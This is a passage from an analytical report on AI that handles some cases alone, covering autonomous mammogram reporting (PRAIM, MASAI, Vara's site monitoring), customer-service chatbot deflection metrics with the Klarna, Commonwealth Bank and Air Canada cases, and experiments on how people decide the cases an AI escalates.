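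Two radiologists read every examination in the study, and each could choose whether to use Vara's software for that examination. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used it. The software tagged examinations that it rated highly unsuspicious as normal. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious examinations normal, the software's "safety net" showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

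Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of those in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have found some of them anyway.

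These rates include a large statistical adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%. Radiologists had used the software more often on examinations that it tagged as normal, so the AI group contained fewer suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and for differences between radiologists. When they tested the method on a comparison where there should have been no effect, the estimate was close to zero. However, women were not randomly assigned, so some unmeasured difference could remain.

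PRAIM is good evidence that the software helps radiologists who choose to use it. But as The Next Web points out, the study did not test the arrangement the certificate now allows.

### Simulating mammograms that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, 56.7% of the total. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15.0% lower. But most of that higher detection rate reflects the help that radiologists got with the other examinations. Counting the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged examinations isolates the cost of automating them:

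| Group | Examinations tagged normal | Cancers found among them | Rate | Share of the group's cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 | 1.2% |
| Control | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 | 2.1% |
| Both | 262,055 | 45 | 1 in 5,800 | 1.6% |

The share of cancers missed is more informative than the AI's accuracy, because cancer is so rare. The AI was right on more than 99.98% of the examinations it tagged, but a program that called every woman healthy would have been right about 99.4% of the time.

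The rate in the control group was almost twice that in the AI group. Only radiologists in the AI group could see the tags, and they typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on an untagged one. They may have trusted the tag and overlooked a few cancers. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, and with so few cancers the gap is barely larger than chance would readily explain. Still, the control group's rate is the safer basis for estimating how many cancers the AI would miss.

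Like the British X-ray comparisons, both figures exclude tumours that the AI and the radiologists all missed. The simulation also assumed that two radiologists would still read every untagged examination, but the certificate requires only one.

In the same data, 3,067 women with tagged examinations across both groups were recalled for further tests, and 3,022 of them turned out not to have cancer. Automation would therefore have spared 67 women a false alarm for each cancer missed. It would also have saved about 126 hours of radiologists' time per missed cancer, if each of the two readers spent 39 seconds on an examination, the average that Eisemann and colleagues measured for tagged ones. A programme with enough radiologists might reject that trade-off, but one with long delays might find more than one extra cancer by using those 126 hours elsewhere.

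Tagged examinations made up 59% of the AI group's examinations but only about 46% of its reading time, because they are quicker to read than the rest.

### What MASAI tested

The best way to test whether a screening method misses cancers is to follow women after a normal result. Cancers diagnosed before the next screening are called interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted them in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

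The trial described in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. The AI also helped them find suspicious areas.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cases. The trial showed that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but chance could explain a gap of 11 cases. The gain was clearer at screening itself, where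 Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had already shown that the AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the AI reported none alone. The trial supports using one reader instead of two for low-risk examinations, but it cannot show what would happen if no radiologist read them.

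Even a trial of full automation would be unlikely to detect the loss that the PRAIM figures imply. The 45 cancers correspond to about 0.1 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them became interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would rise from 1.76 per 1,000, the rate in MASAI's control group, to about 1.86. A trial would need nearly three million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A trial of MASAI's size could rule out a large increase in interval cancers, but screening programmes would have to measure a small one from national cancer records after adopting the system.

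### How Vara monitors its sites

According to the company, the certificate depended on a monitoring system called ATMON as well as on the AI. ATMON sets a threshold for each screening site and checks that it remains suitable. It tracks changes in the mammography equipment, the technical health of the system and daily signals of performance. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these signals moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to having radiologists read every mammogram. The company's announcements do not give these limits, so outsiders cannot judge how large a problem would have to be before radiologists took over.

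Some of these signals show a change much faster than others. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month. If new equipment raised the share of examinations that the AI labelled normal from 57% to 65%, the change would be clear within about a week. The same site would find only about 12 cancers a month. If detection fell by a fifth, it would find about ten, which could easily be chance, and it might take most of a year to be sure that the drop was real.

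None of these signals directly measures how many cancers are among the examinations that nobody reads. Those cancers come to light when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, up to two years later. Random audits would hardly help because such errors are so rare. If radiologists at this site read 3% of the automated examinations, they could expect to find one missed cancer every 14 years. ATMON therefore has to rely mostly on indirect signs that conditions have changed.

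*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography AI in the NHS. In the first study, the AI performed well on 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers then ran a silent trial on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, the AI's scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold. If the AI had been clearing examinations alone at the old threshold, the number it cleared, and possibly the number of cancers it missed, would have differed from what the first study predicted.

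### The rules and how far these systems are in use

In the EU, a manufacturer needs a CE certificate to sell a medical device. For a higher-risk device like Vara's, which is class IIb, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the evidence. Vara has not named the one it used. The certificate lets screening programmes buy the system but does not oblige them to use it, and national guidelines can still require human readers. Germany's programme, for example, follows a binding national guideline and has two radiologists read every examination.

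The EU's AI Act classes AI in devices like these as high-risk and will therefore also require human oversight, but The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed this requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara presents ATMON as the oversight that the Act will require. On that reading, a person must be able to supervise the system and take over, but need not check each case. Regulators have not yet had to decide whether that is enough.

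In the UK, a person must sign every report, so AI cannot report X-rays alone for now. But the NHS already uses an unsupervised AI physiotherapist from the company Flok Health. For smear tests, IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, says the committee that advises on national screening is still gathering evidence on digital methods.

In the US, the FDA authorises each device for a stated use. In 2020 it authorised a second system for diabetic eye disease, EyeArt. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of another in more than 1,200 patients. The company Vara describes its certificate as the first of its kind anywhere, which implies that the FDA had not authorised an equivalent for mammograms by September 2026. In smear testing, AutoPap reported some slides alone, but not every newer system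 does. The FDA's review of the Genius system describes an AI that shows selected cells beside an image of the whole slide and leaves the interpretation to a person.

Eye screening has gone furthest in practice. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, and the company has put its share of the German breast-screening programme at both more than 50% and more than 60%. But those figures include use by radiologists for support, so they don't show how much reporting is autonomous. Muff does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately.

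### Arguments for and against adoption

Supporters argue that screening programmes cannot keep using scarce specialists to confirm that healthy people are healthy. The workload is also growing, because new guidelines recommend extending mammograms to women in their forties and early seventies. Cervical screening has similar staffing problems. IBMS cites a survey in England, Scotland and Wales which found that 60 of 426 posts in the field were vacant.

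Radiologists also miss more cancers than many patients might assume. In MASAI's control group, pairs of radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years. The British study of Google's AI followed women for 39 months. Of the cancers found in that time, a single radiologist had detected 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. Missing another 1% or 2% of the cancers that screening now finds would be a small loss by comparison, particularly if the same software helps radiologists find more of the others.

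That average is little comfort to a woman whose cancer the AI misses, and she may object that nobody looked. A narrow system can also miss disease it was not designed to find. In the IDx-DR trial, the experts noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. IDx-DR did not flag six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma. An eye specialist might have noticed, although many of these patients would not have seen one.

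Liability is easier to settle by contract than by medical evidence. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its results in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It removes one obstacle for clinics that have no eye specialist to take responsibility. Vara's announcements do not mention who would be liable if its AI cleared someone who had cancer.

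A more practical objection is that AI can save much of the work without reporting anything alone. In MASAI, it cut the number of readings by 44% while a radiologist still saw every mammogram. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* reports a modelling estimate that AI-assisted digital slides could reduce staff time in cervical screening by almost 70%, with experts making every final decision. People can overlook abnormal cells even when a machine points to them, as happened in MAVARIC. But a programme that already uses one reader for low-risk mammograms would save at most one more reading on each by automating them, and would lose its last human check.

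## What deflection rates in customer service show

Companies that use AI to answer customers tend to publish how many contacts it handled and how much money it saved. They therefore report large coverage figures but rarely report selective risk, the error rate on the cases the AI handled. They usually don't need regulatory approval, whereas regulators ask how often medical AI is wrong before they license it.

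### How a support system decides to escalate

Suppose a customer writes to the AI assistant of an online shop. The system may pass the contact to a person for any of these reasons:

- The shop reserves the topic for people, as it might with fraud or a death in the family.
- The AI's confidence is low, or its search of the shop's help pages finds nothing relevant.
- The customer asks for a person.
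- The AI keeps failing, for example because the customer has put the same question three times in different words.

A failed search is a rough substitute for low confidence, since it shows that the shop has no page on the subject. The AI may still give a wrong answer after a successful search, because the page may be out of date or the AI may misread it. The operator can also let the language model decide when to pass a case to a person, though in tests the confidence level at which models acted varied widely from one model to another.

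Systems that read cheques or X-rays can pass a case to a person when their confidence falls below a threshold. In customer service, a case is often passed on because the customer has read the AI's answer, found it inadequate and asked for a person. This requires no calibrated score, and the customer may know things the AI doesn't, such as whether the parcel has arrived. But the customer has already received the answer by then, whereas a threshold holds a doubtful answer back. Customers are also better at judging whether an answer is useful than whether it is true. If the AI sends someone the wrong form, they will probably notice and ask for help, but if it wrongly tells them that they have 90 days to claim a refund, they have no reason to ask.

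An operator can also change how often customers ask for a person by making it easier or harder to ask. Moving the button for reaching a person from the first screen to the fourth raises coverage without improving the chatbot's answers. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) warns companies against building such "containment traps". It advises them to show customers how to reach a person whenever the chatbot can't resolve an issue with high confidence, and to give that person the information the customer has already provided.

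### Deflection, containment and resolution

The deflection rate is the share of customer contacts that never reach a human agent, whether or not the AI solved the problem. Containment is narrower and usually means the share of conversations begun with the AI that end without involving a person. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the problem was solved, and each company decides what counts as solved.

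An invented month at the online shop shows how far these can diverge. Of 1,000 contacts, 100 go straight to people because of their topic and 900 start with the AI. In 150 of those, the customer asks for a person before the AI has answered anything. The AI answers the other 750 customers, 100 of whom then ask for a person and get one. That leaves 650 contacts that end without a person:

- 380 customers have their problem solved.
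- 40 leave content with an answer that is wrong.
- 80 come back within a week about the same problem.
- 150 give up.

The shop could truthfully publish any of these rates, as long as it gave the definition:

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, if everyone who got an answer and neither asked for a person nor came back counts as served | 570 of 750 | 76% |
| Containment | 650 of 900 | 72% |
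| Deflection | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |
| Resolution as in the first row, but as a share of all contacts | 570 of 1,000 | 57% |
| Resolution, if those who gave up don't count as served | 420 of 1,000 | 42% |
| Problems actually solved by the AI | 380 of 1,000 | 38% |

The first and fourth rows count the same 570 customers, but their rates differ by 19 points because they use different denominators. A software supplier has a reason to prefer the smaller denominator, which gives the higher rate, and can argue that its AI shouldn't be marked down for contacts it had no chance to answer. The shop's finance department needs the larger one because the shop pays for those contacts too.

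The shop could calculate the first four of these rates from its records, but not the last two. The log looks the same whether a customer closes the window because the answer was right, because they are frustrated, or because they believe a wrong answer. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to ask customers or check the answers.

Selective risk is just as ambiguous. The AI closed 650 contacts on its own and failed to solve 270 of them, or 42%. If the shop treats the customers who gave up as cases the AI never decided, the figure is 120 of 500, or 24%. If the shop counts only wrong answers among the customers who left satisfied, the figure is 40 of 420, or about 10%. The shop can't calculate any of these figures from the deflection rate.

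Counting contacts instead of problems distorts the deflection rate further. Suppose a customer tries the chatbot on three different days without success, then phones about the same problem and a person solves it. Three of the four contacts never reached a person, so the deflection rate is 75%, even though the chatbot didn't solve the problem.

The deflection rate also depends on the mix of contacts. Gartner (2026) reported in July that, in their most recent dealings with customer service, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. Some of the questions they settle that way never reach the company. Suppose a company's AI handles 90% of 600 simple contacts and 20% of 400 complicated ones, for a deflection rate of 62%. If customers take half of the simple questions to ChatGPT instead, the rate falls to 50%, even though the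 company's AI is as good as before.

### What customers want and what the law gives them

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% said that a company using generative AI for customer service must offer a way to reach a human agent, and 50% said that such AI made their dealings with companies easier. A customer can hold both views if the AI answers simple questions quickly and a person is available for the others.

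Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, and the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. Making it easy to switch could therefore raise coverage as well as lower it, because more people might try the AI. Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, advises companies not to require customers to start with AI, and to let it try to resolve a case only when its confidence is high.

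Only 27% of customers say they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, according to Gartner. A company that makes its human agents hard to find might therefore see its deflection rate rise at first and fall later. But these are stated intentions, and people who have no other quick option may well go back to a chatbot they dislike.

AI errors are also becoming more serious, because customers now use AI for more than information. Of those who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them, and among business customers the figure is 74%. A wrongly cancelled subscription is usually harder to fix than a wrong answer about one, because someone has to reverse the cancellation.

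Some governments have made access to a person a legal right. Spain's Law 10/2025 entered into force on 28 December 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). The law, published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), forbids companies to use automated answering as their only channel. Customers dealing with a chatbot or a recorded menu must be able to ask for a person at any moment, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. Customers unhappy with the agent can then ask for a supervisor.

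The law covers suppliers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, along with large companies in other industries. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules of their own sectors first. Kiwa, a certification company, says in its guide *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* that companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, although the law's preamble refers to a six-month adaptation period.

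The EU has a narrower rule for financial services that people buy online or by phone. *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, lets consumers demand to deal with a person before signing the contract if the seller uses a chatbot or automated advice, according to Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms*. Ireland has written this right into its consumer law, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). A US bill from July 2025 would make companies disclose at the start that a customer is dealing with AI and transfer the customer to a person in the US on request, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Gallego (2025).

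A right to speak to a person protects customers who know something is wrong. At the invented shop, it could help the 150 customers who gave up and perhaps the 80 who came back, but not the 40 who believed a wrong answer.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has published more than most companies about its AI assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, had cut repeat inquiries by 25%, and had satisfied customers as well as human agents did. It also said customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

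Klarna's two-thirds figure covers only chats, not phone calls or emails, and it may include chats that the assistant did not resolve. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he called it basically a filter in front of customer support. If Klarna's 2.3 million chats included those that the assistant passed to a person, its deflection rate was lower than two-thirds.

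The claim about 700 agents allows a rough estimate of how much work the assistant replaced. At 160 hours a month each, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. That is far less than the 11 minutes Klarna gave for the previous process. Agents may have handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes may have included waiting, or many of the conversations may have replaced little human work.

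In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, and Klarna resumed recruiting after a pause of more than a year. The new scheme had only two agents at that point, as Ivanova notes, although many reports treated the change as a retreat from AI. Klarna also still used "the few thousand human agents" of outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The assistant had never taken over the whole job. In its first month, the third of chats it didn't handle came to more than a million.

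Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that Klarna's assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries in May 2025, according to a spokesperson, and that by November Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The rise from 700 agents to 853 doesn't imply that the assistant handled a larger share of inquiries, because it is an increase of 22%, while Klarna's active users grew by 32% in a year.

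Klarna's accounts are a useful check on the savings, although they combine customer service with other operations. Fintech Takes (2025) took these annual costs from the document Klarna filed before it listed its shares:

| Year | Customer service and operations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |

Klarna launched the assistant in February 2024, so costs fell about as fast in the year before it as in the year after. The assistant may have kept the decline going once other savings had run out, but the figures can't show that. Costs then rose 20%, from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Klarna, 2025). (Customer Experience Dive gives slightly lower figures for both quarters.) The number of users grew faster than costs, so the cost per active user fell by about 9%. The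 $60 million in savings is an estimate of how much more Klarna would have spent without the assistant, so Klarna could have saved money even though its costs rose.

It is harder to say whether quality suffered. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna said that satisfaction had not dropped. Both could be right, since Leggett also pointed out that many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive. High scores on those can keep the average high even if service on the rest is poor. The claim that the assistant was "on par with human agents" is also weak if the agents were getting the harder cases.

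### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" for phone calls. The bank said the AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the staff's union disputed that figure, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

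In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls. A voice bot can take 2,000 calls a week even as the total grows, either for an unrelated reason or because some callers it failed to help ring again. To tell these explanations apart, the bank needed to compare similar customers with and without the bot, or count how many callers rang back.

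Even if the bot did remove 2,000 calls a week, it is doubtful that this made 45 jobs unnecessary. Shared among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine a day each. If they worked full time, each call would have had to take most of an hour. As with X-rays, the AI also tends to take the quicker cases, so a company's workload falls by a smaller percentage than its number of calls. Suppose the AI deflects 65% of contacts, which would have taken an agent four minutes each, and the remaining 35% take 12 minutes each. The company then saves only 38% of its agents' time, so cutting 65% of the staff would leave too few people to handle the remaining contacts.

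### Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt bought two full-price tickets. He applied for the refund on 17 November but did not receive it.

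The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, went mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it appeared on a page or came from a chatbot. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the ruling puts the total at C$1,630.36, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

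No escalation trigger based on the customer's reaction would have caught this error, because the answer was clear and was what the customer hoped to hear. Moffatt spoke to an employee by phone the same day about the size of the discount, but the tribunal saw no evidence that they discussed late claims. After Moffatt sent a screenshot, Air Canada admitted on 8 February 2023, 89 days after the conversation with the chatbot, that the chatbot's words were misleading. Other customers may have read the same answer in the meantime.

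Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the answer as a script. If so, a confidence threshold might not have helped, because a system can match a question to the right script with high confidence even when the script contains an error. Sending every question about bereavement fares to a person would have worked whether or not the answer was scripted.

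A company may set its threshold too low because it pays for only some of the harm its errors cause. Suppose a conversation with a human agent costs an airline C$8. If each wrong answer cost it C$812, then under Chow's rule it should escalate unless the AI was 99% sure. But few customers will spend 15 months pursuing a claim of this size. If only one in 50 of those who get a wrong answer does so, an error costs the airline about C$16 on average, and the threshold falls to 51%. The other 49 customers bear their own losses, which don't appear in the airline's accounts.

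### Errors in contacts that no person saw

Companies usually cite repeat contacts and satisfaction scores as evidence that their AI answers well. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the most informative figure of this kind, because a customer who asks again probably still has the problem. But the figure is hard to interpret without the original rate, since a fall from 4% to 3% and a fall from 40% to 30% are both 25% drops. The rate would also fall if more customers gave up or took their second question to ChatGPT.

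Satisfaction scores have a different weakness, because customers give good ratings to wrong answers that please them. If Air Canada had asked the customer to rate its chatbot on 11 November, the rating would probably have been high. The company would most likely have recorded the conversation as deflected and contained, and under many definitions it would also have counted as resolved.

Klarna's records are fairly good evidence that an AI can take part in a large share of a company's contacts for more than a year when many of the questions are simple. Commonwealth Bank's experience shows the risk of estimating staffing needs directly from the number of deflected calls. But everything these companies have reported is consistent with an error rate of either 1% or 10% among the contacts that no person saw.

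Such errors would be easier to measure in customer service than in breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. A company already has the transcript of each chat and its refund policy, so an employee could check a random sample of the AI's answers the same day.

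## Experiments on how people handle the escalated cases

Studies of selective automation often assume how well people will handle the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, and many simulations reuse answers from people who handled every case without an AI. Both approaches can mislead, because people who receive only the escalated cases see a harder and different mix, perhaps with a longer queue, and may know that the AI did not decide these cases.

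### How much harder the cases are

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind set off the cameras so often that about seven in ten photographs show no animal. An AI judged whether each photograph showed an animal, and escalated about 1% of them. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it escalated.

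People also found the escalated photographs hard. The volunteers who originally labelled the collection were right 96.1% of the time. Bondi and colleagues showed 80 escalated photographs to 198 people recruited online. When told nothing about what the AI had done, these people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison with the volunteers exaggerates the drop, because the online recruits were less practised and the researchers had picked photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Even so, an operator who expected 96% accuracy on the escalated photographs would have been far too optimistic.

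The drop in accuracy was much smaller in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Without the AI's estimates, participants were right on 68.9% of all statements and on 64% of those the AI was unsure about. Their estimates were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so different statements tended to be difficult for each. In the Serengeti experiment, the same photographs were difficult for both people and the AI. People working without the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified.

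### How much work is left

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Staff spend three minutes on each of 600 simple claims and nine minutes on each of the other 400, for a total of 90 hours. If an AI takes over the simple claims, it automates 60% of the cases but removes only 30 hours, a third of the work. If staff also need a minute per escalated claim to find out why the AI escalated it, the saving falls to 26%.

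Even without that extra minute, the insurer needs 10 people working six productive hours a day, compared with 15 before. A manager who cut the staff by 60% would keep six. They could decide 240 claims a day, so the backlog would grow by 160 a day.

Published estimates can contain the same mistake. Bondi and colleagues calculated that their AI would cut a month's sorting from 302 hours to about three. They assumed ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, although their paper says an easy photograph takes one second. At one second for each easy photograph, people would have needed about 33 hours. Automating 99% of the photographs would then still save about 91% of the time.

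Waiting times can rise much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, one worker handles cases that arrive at random and vary in length. If the worker is busy for a share u of the time, then:

**Average wait before work starts = u/(1 − u) × average handling time.**

For nine-minute claims, the wait is 36 minutes when the worker is busy 80% of the time, 81 minutes at 90% and almost three hours at 95%. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same load, but their waits still climb steeply as they approach full capacity. If the insurer's coverage fell from 60% to 55%, people would receive 450 claims a day instead of 400. A team that had been busy 90% of the time would then receive slightly more work than it could finish.

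None of the experiments in this section put people under the pressure of a growing backlog, so a team that has one may be less accurate than the people in these experiments were.

### When abnormal cases become more common

Removing normal cases raises the share of abnormal ones among the rest, and people miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is more common. Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect in 2005 with artificial images of luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

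Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among radiologists in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12%.

This research implies that readers will miss fewer abnormalities once an AI has removed normal cases. They will probably also raise more false alarms, because much of the effect comes from a greater willingness to call something abnormal. But the change may be small. In Germany's PRAIM study, the AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If people had read only the rest, the share with cancer among the mammograms they read would have risen from about 0.6% to 1.4%, which is still low. In the British silent trial of chest X-rays, abnormal X-rays were already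 common, so removing some normal ones would have changed the mix only modestly. The prediction is also about how people read a given image, so their average accuracy could still fall because the images left to them are harder.

Trainees might lose useful practice if AI handles the easy cases. The experiments in this section were too short to test that, and most participants were not trainees. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. An AI that helps with every case also differs from one that takes over the easy cases, so this is only weak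 evidence about trainees.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, learns from past cases when to rely on an AI and when to rely on a clinician. It compares how often the AI and the clinicians were right in each range of the AI's confidence score, and defers to the clinicians where they did better. This simple form of learning to defer needs only the AI's score, not the image. On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%.

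The calculation used readings that clinicians had made before CoDoC existed. It therefore assumes that a clinician who receives a case from the AI will decide it as they would have done anyway. Bondi and colleagues, whose team included Dvijotham, tested this assumption with their escalated photographs. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions, which varied whether a note said that the AI had deferred and whether it gave the AI's prediction. The two figures marked "about" follow from the published averages:

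| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% correct | About 56.5% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% correct | About 59% |

Knowing that the AI had deferred made people more accurate. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people took, which might have confirmed this explanation.

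Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate. When they saw it without the note about deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had classified incorrectly. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so seeing those could change their accuracy less. The AI's incorrect predictions were on photographs where people were unsure and easily swayed.

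A note about deferral can also do harm, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found among 259 American clinicians. The clinicians treated patients in written case descriptions for sudden breathing failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician first decided three cases without an AI and then six with one. For a random half of the clinicians, the AI showed all its predictions. For the others, it withheld those likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the conditions on which the AI's predictions were wrong or withheld:

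| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about pneumonia, for example, as a sign that the patient did not have it. They may also have settled on another cause for which the AI still showed a prediction for that patient. In the Serengeti experiment, the AI escalated each photograph as a whole, so there were no other predictions about the same photograph to draw people's attention.

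Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. Tiredness does not explain the whole pattern well, because unneeded treatments hardly rose when the AI withheld its predictions.

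In this study, the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions the AI withheld, so it withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A real system would sometimes show a wrong prediction made with high confidence, and its users would probably do worse.

### Giving people the AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to read past chest X-rays. Each radiologist saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it used only the X-rays.

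The AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates closer to its own but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, as it is on the cases it escalates. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

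The researchers explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of information. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an abnormality is present:

**New log-odds = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log-odds.**

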